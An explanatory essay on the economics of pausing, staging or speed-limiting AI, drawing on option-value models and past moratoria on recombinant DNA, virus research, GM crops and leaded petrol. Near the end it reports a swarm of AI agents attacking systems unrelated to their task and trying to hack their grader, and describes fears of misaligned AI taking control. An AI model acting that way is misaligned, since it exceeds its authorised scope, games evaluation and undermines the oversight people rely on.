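Waiting can be worthwhile even if research might miss a danger. Suppose that one period of research would expose a bad technology with probability *s*, and that the government goes ahead if researchers find nothing. Over two periods, waiting is worth 2.8 + 3.2*s*, so it beats permanent deployment only if *s* is above 87.5 percent. Over ten periods, a chance of about 10 percent is enough. Someone who thinks AI's effects will last for generations can therefore justify a short delay for research, even if the research would probably find nothing.

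These results depend on the odds, which nobody knows under Knightian uncertainty. If the chance of a good technology were 65 percent instead of 60, allowing it permanently would beat waiting by 7.4 to 6.5 in the two-period version. The example also treats waiting as harmless apart from the benefits lost in the meantime, and assumes people can still enjoy the technology later. But the OECD guidance notes that a policy can also do irreversible harm, as it would to patients who died waiting for a cure.

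The prospect of learning can even justify taking more risk today. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modelled an activity whose harm builds up over time, as with greenhouse gas emissions. People who expect to learn more may hold back in case the news is bad, or carry on because they can cut back sharply later if they have to. With logarithmic utility these two effects cancel exactly. The prospect of learning justifies more caution only if, as people get richer, the value of extra income falls more slowly than it does with logarithmic utility. Being unable to undo the damage is a further reason for caution.

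### If time alone brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They make four main assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage increases with the technology's capabilities.
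- If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.
- Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage and expanding to others as people become less worried. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, and that half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. By their formula, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent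 to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and to about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because more of its benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. This holds only if the damage from a disaster in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

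The figure of 40 years shouldn't guide AI policy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first it offers no benefit to justify any risk. Their formula then implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. If it started out 50 percent better, about 12 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately, and all of them within about 29 years. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers.

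Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning is a more serious problem. They defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in wide use. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which security researchers can try out in a laboratory. But they also count mass unemployment among the possible disasters, and it is hard to see how anyone could discover that AI causes it if employers weren't using AI. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

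The model also gives little support to a pause in training. In the model, the technology keeps improving even when nobody uses it, and society delays only its use. A halt to development would stop the improvement that eventually makes adoption worthwhile.

Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that are higher in more dangerous sectors. Where governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets safer sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looks low enough.

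### If people learn by using the technology

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached very different conclusions by changing the assumption about learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses AI. He compares this learning by doing with learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". The table shows how each changes the best level of early adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm.

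| | People can undo adoption | People cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists make no change |

The pessimist's case is the most surprising. Suppose that the technology in the two-period example has only a 40 percent chance of being good, so that using it brings an expected loss of 0.8 per period. If nobody could learn anything, the government should never allow it. But if one period of use reveals the truth and the government can then withdraw it, allowing it is worth:

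−0.8 + 0.4 × 10 = 3.2

The government accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn what the technology does. If it can't withdraw the technology, most of the gain from learning disappears. Under Gans's assumptions, the best policy is then to let about 42 percent of the economy use the technology, which is worth only 0.03 more than never allowing it.

Much depends on how many people must use a technology before its harms become visible. In the original example, suppose that a permanent trial in 5 percent of the economy would reveal the truth. The trial would bring an expected 0.14 in the first period. In the second, the government would extend a good technology to everyone or leave a bad one in that 5 percent:

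0.14 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 8 = 5.98

A small trial that reveals a technology's effects is almost as good as learning the truth by waiting, and it works even if we would learn nothing by just waiting. Such a trial can therefore be better than either full release or a pause in which nobody learns anything.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies trials of this kind, which software companies call beta tests. In the paper's model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it on a limited number of people first. A test with more users is more likely to produce useful information. A developer who bears little of the harm to others will release too widely, and one who is also more optimistic than the rest of society will test too little.

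Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxing a company for the harm it causes, as economists often recommend, fails if developers and regulators disagree about the danger. A developer who thinks a system is safe does not expect to pay much tax on its damage, so the tax hardly affects the decision to release it. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer could get a lower tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator itself to choose between immediate release and a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

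In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give only selected users access to a model called Claude Mythos, partly to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely. Sam Altman's view is that the only appropriate way to deal with the long-term risks is "to ship product and learn". Both are forms of learning by doing, but a limited release exposes far fewer people to a mistake.

Guerreiro and colleagues make two assumptions that may overstate how informative tests are. They treat the short-run effect of an AI system as its long-run effect plus random noise that averages zero, so early tests are not biased in either direction. But people like a warm manner in a chatbot much more in the first conversation than a month later, so early reactions overstate its lasting appeal. They also assume that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, which rules out effects that appear only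 once nearly everyone uses a technology.

Companies that buy AI sometimes have their own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper by a technology investor, models a company that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. If the company can't easily upgrade what it installs, rapid AI progress can make it sensible to postpone the full investment. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth the pilot's cost. This kind of caution protects the company from buying an outdated system but doesn't protect people outside the company.

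### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, which could mean developing it further or deploying it more widely, and it can never scale back down. More scale brings more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. Waiting lowers the risk of a permanent mistake but delays both the benefits and the information that comes from greater scale. Neither scale nor time alone reveals every side effect, because some appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time.

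The company may know more about the technology than the regulator does. It is also keener than society to take risks, because it collects an unusually large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. To address both problems, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as new evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes.

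Their main result is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. This is roughly because a company this keen to scale up will go slower than the limit only if it has bad news about the technology, which would make society want to slow down too. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to extract it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which included only learning by doing, recommended a fixed tax combined with a strict limit on experimentation.

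The guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the company knows and wants. The regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is bad and an idea of how its benefits and harms grow with scale, so the result doesn't solve the problem of Knightian uncertainty, let alone ignorance. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. The best limit might be so high that no company would reach it.

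Another reason to go slowly is that people need time to prepare. If researchers or lawmakers can make a dangerous technology safe, and this is easier while its scale is small, limiting how fast it grows gives them more time to do it. This could justify delay even if nobody learned anything new about the danger.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the 2023 pause letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The first reason is weak. A good outcome doesn't show that a risk was worth taking, and families have linked several deaths to long conversations with chatbots. The second reason is stronger, since much of what researchers now know about agents, attachment to chatbots and AI's effects on work comes from systems that did not exist in March 2023.

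### What small trials can show

The best pace for AI depends on which of its effects people can discover before nearly everyone is using it. Some are easy to study on a small scale and others are almost impossible:

| Effect | How researchers could learn about it | Is a small trial enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a particular task | Give AI to some workers at random | Yes |
| Attachment to a chatbot over a month | Assign people to different chatbots at random | Yes |
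| Rare delusions | Compare very large groups of users | No, but a partial release may be |
| Wages in an occupation | Follow many employers as they adopt AI | No |
| Whether classmates confide in each other | Assign whole schools at random | Partly |
| Growing up with AI | Follow children into adulthood | No |

A small trial can give misleading results about wages. A translator who starts using AI while her competitors do not can finish more work and earn more. If every translator does the same, the price of a translation may fall, and her pay may fall with it. In a trial with a hundred translators, AI could raise their incomes even if general use would lower them.

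Gans makes a similar point about what he calls equilibrium effects, which appear only after people have adjusted to one another. He adds that a trial can make a technology look worse than it is. Generative AI may demotivate students at first because it makes their work harder to assess, then help them later by giving each a personal tutor. A regulator who saw only the early results might block something useful.

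Waiting to learn is more promising for rare harms to individuals. If a company with a billion users gave a new model to a random 1 percent of them, researchers could compare those ten million people with the rest, who would not have to wait very long for the model. Ten million is more than enough to detect a doubling of a problem that normally affects one person in a thousand, as long as researchers can find out who develops it.

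Trials with whole schools or towns can capture some of the effects people have on each other. If every pupil in a school has an AI companion, researchers can see whether friendships there differ from friendships in schools without AI companions. But the pupils would still have friends, parents and employers outside the school who don't have one.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes simulating technologies that don't exist yet in experiments and measuring how people behave. This is an inexpensive way to learn about a technology without deploying it. But an afternoon-long simulation can't show what habits people would form over ten years, and researchers can only simulate a technology that someone has already imagined.

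### What people would do with the extra time

A delay is only as useful as what people learn or do during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because that year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying how to align them with trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models become dangerously capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

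His answer for 2023 is too dismissive. In October of that year, researchers at his own company published a study of sycophancy in the chatbots of the time, yet sycophancy in a much more capable model still surprised OpenAI in 2025. People could have used extra time in 2023 to develop tests for it. But he is probably right that the time would have been much less valuable then, since nobody could have studied how large groups of AI agents behave before such groups existed.

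His answer for 2026 is mainly about a specific harm, loss of control. He also wants to give the public time to discuss how society should use AI, which is different from finding out what AI does to wages or friendships. Anyone who wants a pause because those effects are unpredictable needs a separate answer to his question.

During a halt to training, researchers could still learn from the models that people already use. More than a billion people could continue to use them, and more employers could adopt them, while the technology stayed the same. AI had a part in so little American work in mid-2026 that its economic effects could grow considerably without any new models. Economists could follow those effects for a year or two, and psychologists could finish a long study before the chatbot in it became obsolete. A six-month pause in March 2023 would have taught them much less, because far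 fewer people used AI then.

During a single long pause, researchers would be learning about the models of 2026. That would help with systems that are a little better, but perhaps not with systems that can do a person's whole job. Someone who spent a decade watching people use pocket calculators would have learned very little about the smartphone. A long pause is therefore a poor way to learn about much more capable AI. Several shorter pauses, each after a moderate improvement, would let researchers check whether their forecasts from one generation of models held for the next.

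People also don't learn about a technology's effects automatically, as fifteen years of heavy social media use showed. Researchers might learn almost nothing from a two-year pause with no planned studies and no access to data, and in the two-period example, a delay in which nothing is learned is worse than going ahead.

### How far people can undo mass adoption

The value of waiting also depends on how hard a decision would be to reverse. Companies can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o, but not one whose weights they have published.

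Withdrawing one model is much easier than giving up a whole technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes some changes as "practically irreversible". This can happen because people's lives come to depend on a technology. People could in principle stop using electricity, for example, but hospitals and water supplies depend on it. It can also happen because a technology permanently changes people's incentives, as nuclear weapons did for great powers in conflict.

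Even very common products can disappear if people find substitutes. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans cites leaded petrol and refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, both of which governments eventually banned. But reversal was slow for leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923 and was still sold for cars in one country until 2021. The ban also couldn't undo the harm to people who had already breathed in the lead.

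Some effects of AI are also harder to reverse than others. A school can ban chatbots next term, but students who have already left will still have missed the practice of writing their own essays. An employer that replaced its translators with AI can advertise for new ones, but many of the old ones will have moved to other work, and few students will have trained to replace them. Personal habits may be easier to change, since people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks quickly began to spend more time with others.

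Some habits, such as teenagers' use of social media, are hard to give up alone. Governments can act for the whole group. Australia barred children under 16 from major platforms in December 2025, but by then a generation had already grown up using them.

Mass adoption of AI is therefore only partly reversible. In the two-period example, suppose people learn the technology's effects after one period whether or not the government allows it, and have a chance *r* of then being able to undo its adoption. Allowing it now is worth 5.6 + 3.2*r*, which is better than waiting if *r* is above 12.5 percent. If the technology lasts for ten periods, *r* has to be above about 90 percent. People who expect AI's effects to last a long time should wait unless they are very confident that they could reverse course.

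They can also try to make reversal easier. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, could keep enough radiologists in practice to manage without it. That would cost money every year, but patients would benefit from AI in the meantime. Gans recommends making reversal easier instead of pausing, together with more small-scale experiments and continual research into unintended effects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends careful trial and error, so that people learn what AI assistants do before undesirable features become embedded in society.

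## What earlier moratoria cost and taught

Scientists and governments have halted work on new technologies several times because nobody knew how dangerous the work was. These halts give some evidence of how much people learn during a pause and what they lose by pausing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They could soon copy genes from almost any species inside bacteria. Some worried that harmless gut bacteria might acquire genes that made them resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer, and might then escape from the laboratory, though nobody knew how likely this was.

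In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop the recombinant DNA experiments that worried the group most until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met seven months later at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

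Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that the participants had little data to base this decision on. They had learned little about the danger during the moratorium, but it gave them time to work out precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and some had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Most of the evidence came later, from experiments done under these rules after a short pause had made the work safer. In 1979, for example, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reported giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus was. NIH began relaxing its rules in stages that year. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments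 with no documented hazard to public health.

Nobody seems to have estimated the moratorium's cost, but the rules that followed it slowed some useful work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its research on the human insulin gene to a high-security government laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, avoided the rules by assembling the gene from chemicals, and made human insulin first.

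The scientists at Asilomar considered hazards they could name but whose probability they could not estimate, a situation close to Knightian uncertainty. They left out biological warfare, gene therapy and the environmental effects of modified crops. Berg explains that these were still far in the future, and that the organisers expected people to deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable". He adds that very few participants foresaw how widely the technology would spread. The pause therefore did nothing to reduce ignorance about the technology's wider effects on society.

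### The pause in virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. Supporters thought such research could help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared an accident could start one. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after three years and two months.

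Government advisers used the pause to commission a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and to hold two symposia. The health department then adopted eight criteria for deciding which experiments to fund. One requires that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the result "a small step forward". He pointed out that researchers could always meet the requirement about safer methods by choosing a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer.

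The pause produced a better procedure but little new knowledge about the danger. The consultants who wrote the assessment could compare the risks of different experiments, but they had too few data on laboratory accidents to say how large the risks were. Systematic records of mistakes in ordinary laboratories would have supplied some of the missing data without requiring risky experiments. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University also regretted that the government ended the pause before finding out whether the new procedure worked.

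The cost is hard to estimate. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, described colleagues whose work was in limbo and who spent much of their time justifying it. He said nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward. The halt was also incomplete. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

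In July 2026 the government went much further, announcing what NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy covers only federally supported work for now, and that the American Society for Microbiology expects it to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

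### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved almost no new genetically modified (GM) crops, although no law imposed a halt. In *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing for the US Congress, Hanrahan (2006) explains that a group of member states refused to apply the approval rules until the EU adopted stricter ones on labelling and tracing. People worried about unforeseen effects on health and the environment. Many had also lost faith in regulators over "mad cow disease", which British authorities had at first insisted could not spread to people who ate beef. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the EU approved a variety of GM maize for human consumption.

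Scientists learned a good deal about GM crops in these years. The European Commission's research programme for 2001–2010 included 50 safety projects and cost €200 million, according to IISD's *EU Commission Releases Report on EU-Funded Research on Genetically Modified Crops* (2010). In an announcement republished by Wired-Gov, the Commission concluded from this research that no evidence linked GM organisms to higher risks than conventional ones. More than 300 researchers later signed a statement that the evidence was too thin and contradictory to settle the question. But in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

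The halt was only partly responsible for what Europeans learned about GM crops. The EU had begun funding the research long before, and much of the evidence came from countries that kept planting. Farmers worldwide grew 134 million hectares of GM crops in 2009, so Europeans could learn from others' experience while they waited.

Estimates of the halt's cost measure different things. Hanrahan reports that American maize exports to the EU fell by more than 90% from about $300 million a year before the halt. American exporters lost those sales, but they could sell some of the maize elsewhere, and farmers in other countries may have gained. *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) estimates that European farmers could earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they grew GM crops wherever it suited them. Over six years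 that would come to €2.7–5.6 billion, although the estimate reflects the crops and prices of about 2010.

The halt, which people defended on environmental grounds, may also have harmed the environment. A modelling study described in the Global Plant Council's *Genetic engineering can have a positive effect on the climate* estimates that wider use of GM crops could prevent emissions equal to 7.5 percent of those from EU farming. Higher yields in Europe would lead farmers elsewhere, particularly in Brazil, to clear less land.

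*Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* applies option value theory to one GM crop to estimate how large the irreversible damage would have to be for such a halt to be worthwhile. This makes it possible to judge the halt without knowing how bad the damage might be. By this estimate, the halt was the right decision if the average household valued the possible damage at €1 a year or more. The threshold is this low because the benefits forgone, around €169 million a year, were spread over well over a hundred million households.

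The result shows that caution about a single crop can be cheap, but it is not evidence of danger. People might be willing to pay €1 a year to avoid almost any vague threat, and the total would grow quickly if they did so for every new product.

Better evidence did not lead to much more planting. GM crops covered about 0.1 million of the EU's 102 million hectares of arable land in 2009. In 2015 a law let member states ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and 17 of the 28 did so across their whole territory. Many opponents also objected to corporate control of seeds or didn't want GM food, and safety research could not resolve those objections.

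### Short pauses and lasting bans

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, some opponents of a long pause observed that moratoria tend either to end quickly, as the pauses on recombinant DNA and virus research did, or to become lasting bans, as the halts on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests did. They feared that an AI pause would last because no company could prove that a new system was safe, so the conditions for ending the pause might never be met.

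The table shows how five halts turned out:

| Halt | What happened first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | It broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing | A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists ended it after seven months | NIH set strict rules, then relaxed them |
| GM crops in the EU, 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004 | Most member states banned cultivation |
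| Virus research in the US, 2014 | NIH ended it after three years | The government banned federal funding in 2026 |
| Older nuclear reactors in Germany, 2011 | A three-month shutdown became permanent | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

Only the German and recombinant DNA cases fit the pattern neatly. The virus research pause could reasonably be called temporary in 2023, but three years later the government banned much the same work. The pause may not have caused the ban, since the ban followed a pandemic that some people blame on laboratory research. The GM halt formally ended, but most of the restraint continued. The nuclear test halt collapsed before governments reached a lasting agreement.

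These five hand-picked cases suggest that the official end of a halt is a poor guide to how much restraint remains, but they can't show how likely an AI pause is to become permanent. Berg gives a plausible reason why the recombinant DNA rules kept loosening. The scientists who drew them up wanted the research to continue, and they finished before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed".

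### False alarms and missed warnings

These halts show what can be lost through caution. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments were warned of a danger and did nothing. The agency, which advises the EU, published the report in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The second volume also includes a search for false alarms.

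Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this definition:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return. It was wrong.
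- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and the epidemic never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which it wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

The swine flu programme, which had a budget of $135 million, vaccinated 40 million people before officials stopped it. The vaccine led to some deaths. One of the government's expert advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected this because they thought they could not distribute the stored vaccine fast enough. They vaccinated immediately as a precaution, and waiting for clearer evidence would have avoided the harm.

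About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, regulators had taken no action, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the problem was a remedy that might create a new danger.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their count can't support this. They took most of their false-alarm cases from a handful of books by critics of regulation, and nobody knows how well those books represent regulation in general. The European Environment Agency chose its missed warnings because governments had missed them, so comparing the two collections is weak evidence of which mistake is more common.

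The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. Hansen and Tickner note that America's long halt in building nuclear power stations could not qualify in any case, because no regulator had formally imposed it. By that reasoning, Europe's halt on GM crops could not qualify either. It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. Among the cases they considered settled and in which the risk itself was the issue, four were false alarms and roughly 30 were real dangers, so about one in eight was false.

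A different selection gives a much higher share of false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public warnings about health from 1948 to 1971, using a list that another researcher published in 1977. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not. Mazur included warnings that led to no regulation, so his figure measures how often people raise a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner's measures how often governments act on one. Mazur's list is therefore the better guide to how much trust a new warning deserves, though neither figure gives the odds that a warning about AI is valid.

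### What people knew about leaded petrol

Lead in petrol is one of the missed warnings in the agency's collection. Collingridge's example includes it among the effects of the car that nobody could have anticipated in 1908, though people had anticipated it by the mid-1920s.

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, less than two years after leaded petrol went on sale, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after inhaling the compound, some of them hallucinating violently. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

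A moratorium on leaded petrol began in May 1925, when the manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, many of them drivers or garage workers. It found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, but cautioned that longer exposure might be harmful and called for further research with public funds. Sales resumed in 1926. The government did not pay for the research, and for the next four decades scientists funded by the industry did most of it.

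The pause on leaded petrol failed because the committee spent only a few months looking for an effect that develops slowly, and nobody continued the work. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, despite showing no obvious signs of poisoning. A 2022 study led by Michael McFarland estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol.

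Experts foresaw the kind of harm leaded gasoline would cause and how it would escape notice, but not its size or its effect on children's intelligence. This weakens the premise that a technology's effects cannot be forecast. Collingridge's dilemma also fits this case poorly, because the need for change was visible while change was still easy, and the developers knew that alcohol could prevent knocking.

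But Henderson knew from long experience what lead does to the body, and had only to ask whether enough of it would reach people. Nobody has similar knowledge of AI's social effects, such as what happens to friendships when everyone has an AI companion. His warning also looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have in 1925, since many equally confident warnings have been wrong. His example supports investigating specific warnings properly more than it supports restraint based on harms that nobody has described.

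### From laboratories to competing companies

The pauses in recombinant DNA and virus research were relatively easy to impose because the researchers depended on public grants, which NIH could withhold to enforce its rules. The leading AI companies fund their work through private investment and sales, and none of them stopped training in response to the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work even for newer disputes in biology, because many of them involve economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement. The scientists of 1974 gained public trust by acting against their own immediate interests. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes even then, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method during the moratorium. But there was not yet a biotechnology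 industry with billions of dollars invested in it. An AI company that paused alone could lose its customers and staff to a competitor within months.

Europe's experience with GM crops shows that governments can restrain competing companies if they control access to a market. European governments did so for years despite opposition from large firms and the United States, which took the EU to the World Trade Organization and largely won. But GM crops are easier to keep out than AI systems, because they arrive by the shipload and laboratories can test samples, while people can reach a chatbot over the internet or download a model's weights.

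In all these cases, people feared mainly for health or the environment, and researchers could test many of the dangers in laboratory or field trials. But many effects on wages and relationships appear only when a large part of society uses a technology. The organisers of Asilomar postponed questions about such effects, and a similar three-day conference on AI could not answer them either.

A partial halt could help here, as it did with GM crops. If some countries restricted AI companions for children and others didn't, researchers could compare how the children's friendships developed, though only roughly, because the countries would differ in other ways too. A worldwide pause might prevent more harm, but researchers would have no comparison group.

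## Pauses, speed limits, staged release and resilience for AI

Most proposals to restrain AI would limit the training of new models. But AI changes wages and friendships mainly when many people use it, and use can keep growing after training stops. By Korinek and colleagues' estimates, AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026. Even if companies never trained another model, and AI could still affect only 14 percent of tasks, people might come to use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time instead of 10. The share would then rise to:

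0.14 × 0.60 = 8.4 percent

That is six times as much. With better models, the figure reaches 30 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario, so a halt to training would keep AI's economic effects well below their possible peak. A halt would still allow a large change that nobody can forecast, and would do even less for a parent who worries about teenagers confiding in chatbots, because those chatbots already exist.

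Limits on training suit dangers that don't depend on wide use. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This could happen before the agents have any paying customers, so rules about public release might come too late.

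Such limits also suit irreversible harms, like the theft of a dangerous model's weights. They are easier to enforce than limits on use, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Nobody could monitor everyone who uses a chatbot.

### Proposals for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

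The scientific condition is mainly about named harms, because scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable without knowing what it would do to employment. The demand for public support is broader, because people could withhold support over any worry, including that nobody knows what will happen.

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that would put such a ban into practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

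- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, there would be no restriction.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty's upper limit. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computation. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running non-stop at half their top speed, would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

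Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous. Unpredictability therefore determines how strict the treaty is, but they want a halt, possibly for decades, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to take control from humanity. They think humanity could probably survive the other dangers they list, including economic upheaval from rapid automation, though they add that a halt would help with mass unemployment too.

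In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, describes the bill from an opponent's point of view. The bill's main terms include a pause of indeterminate length, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill's title identifies superintelligence as the danger, but a pause with no fixed end would also hold back unforeseen effects.

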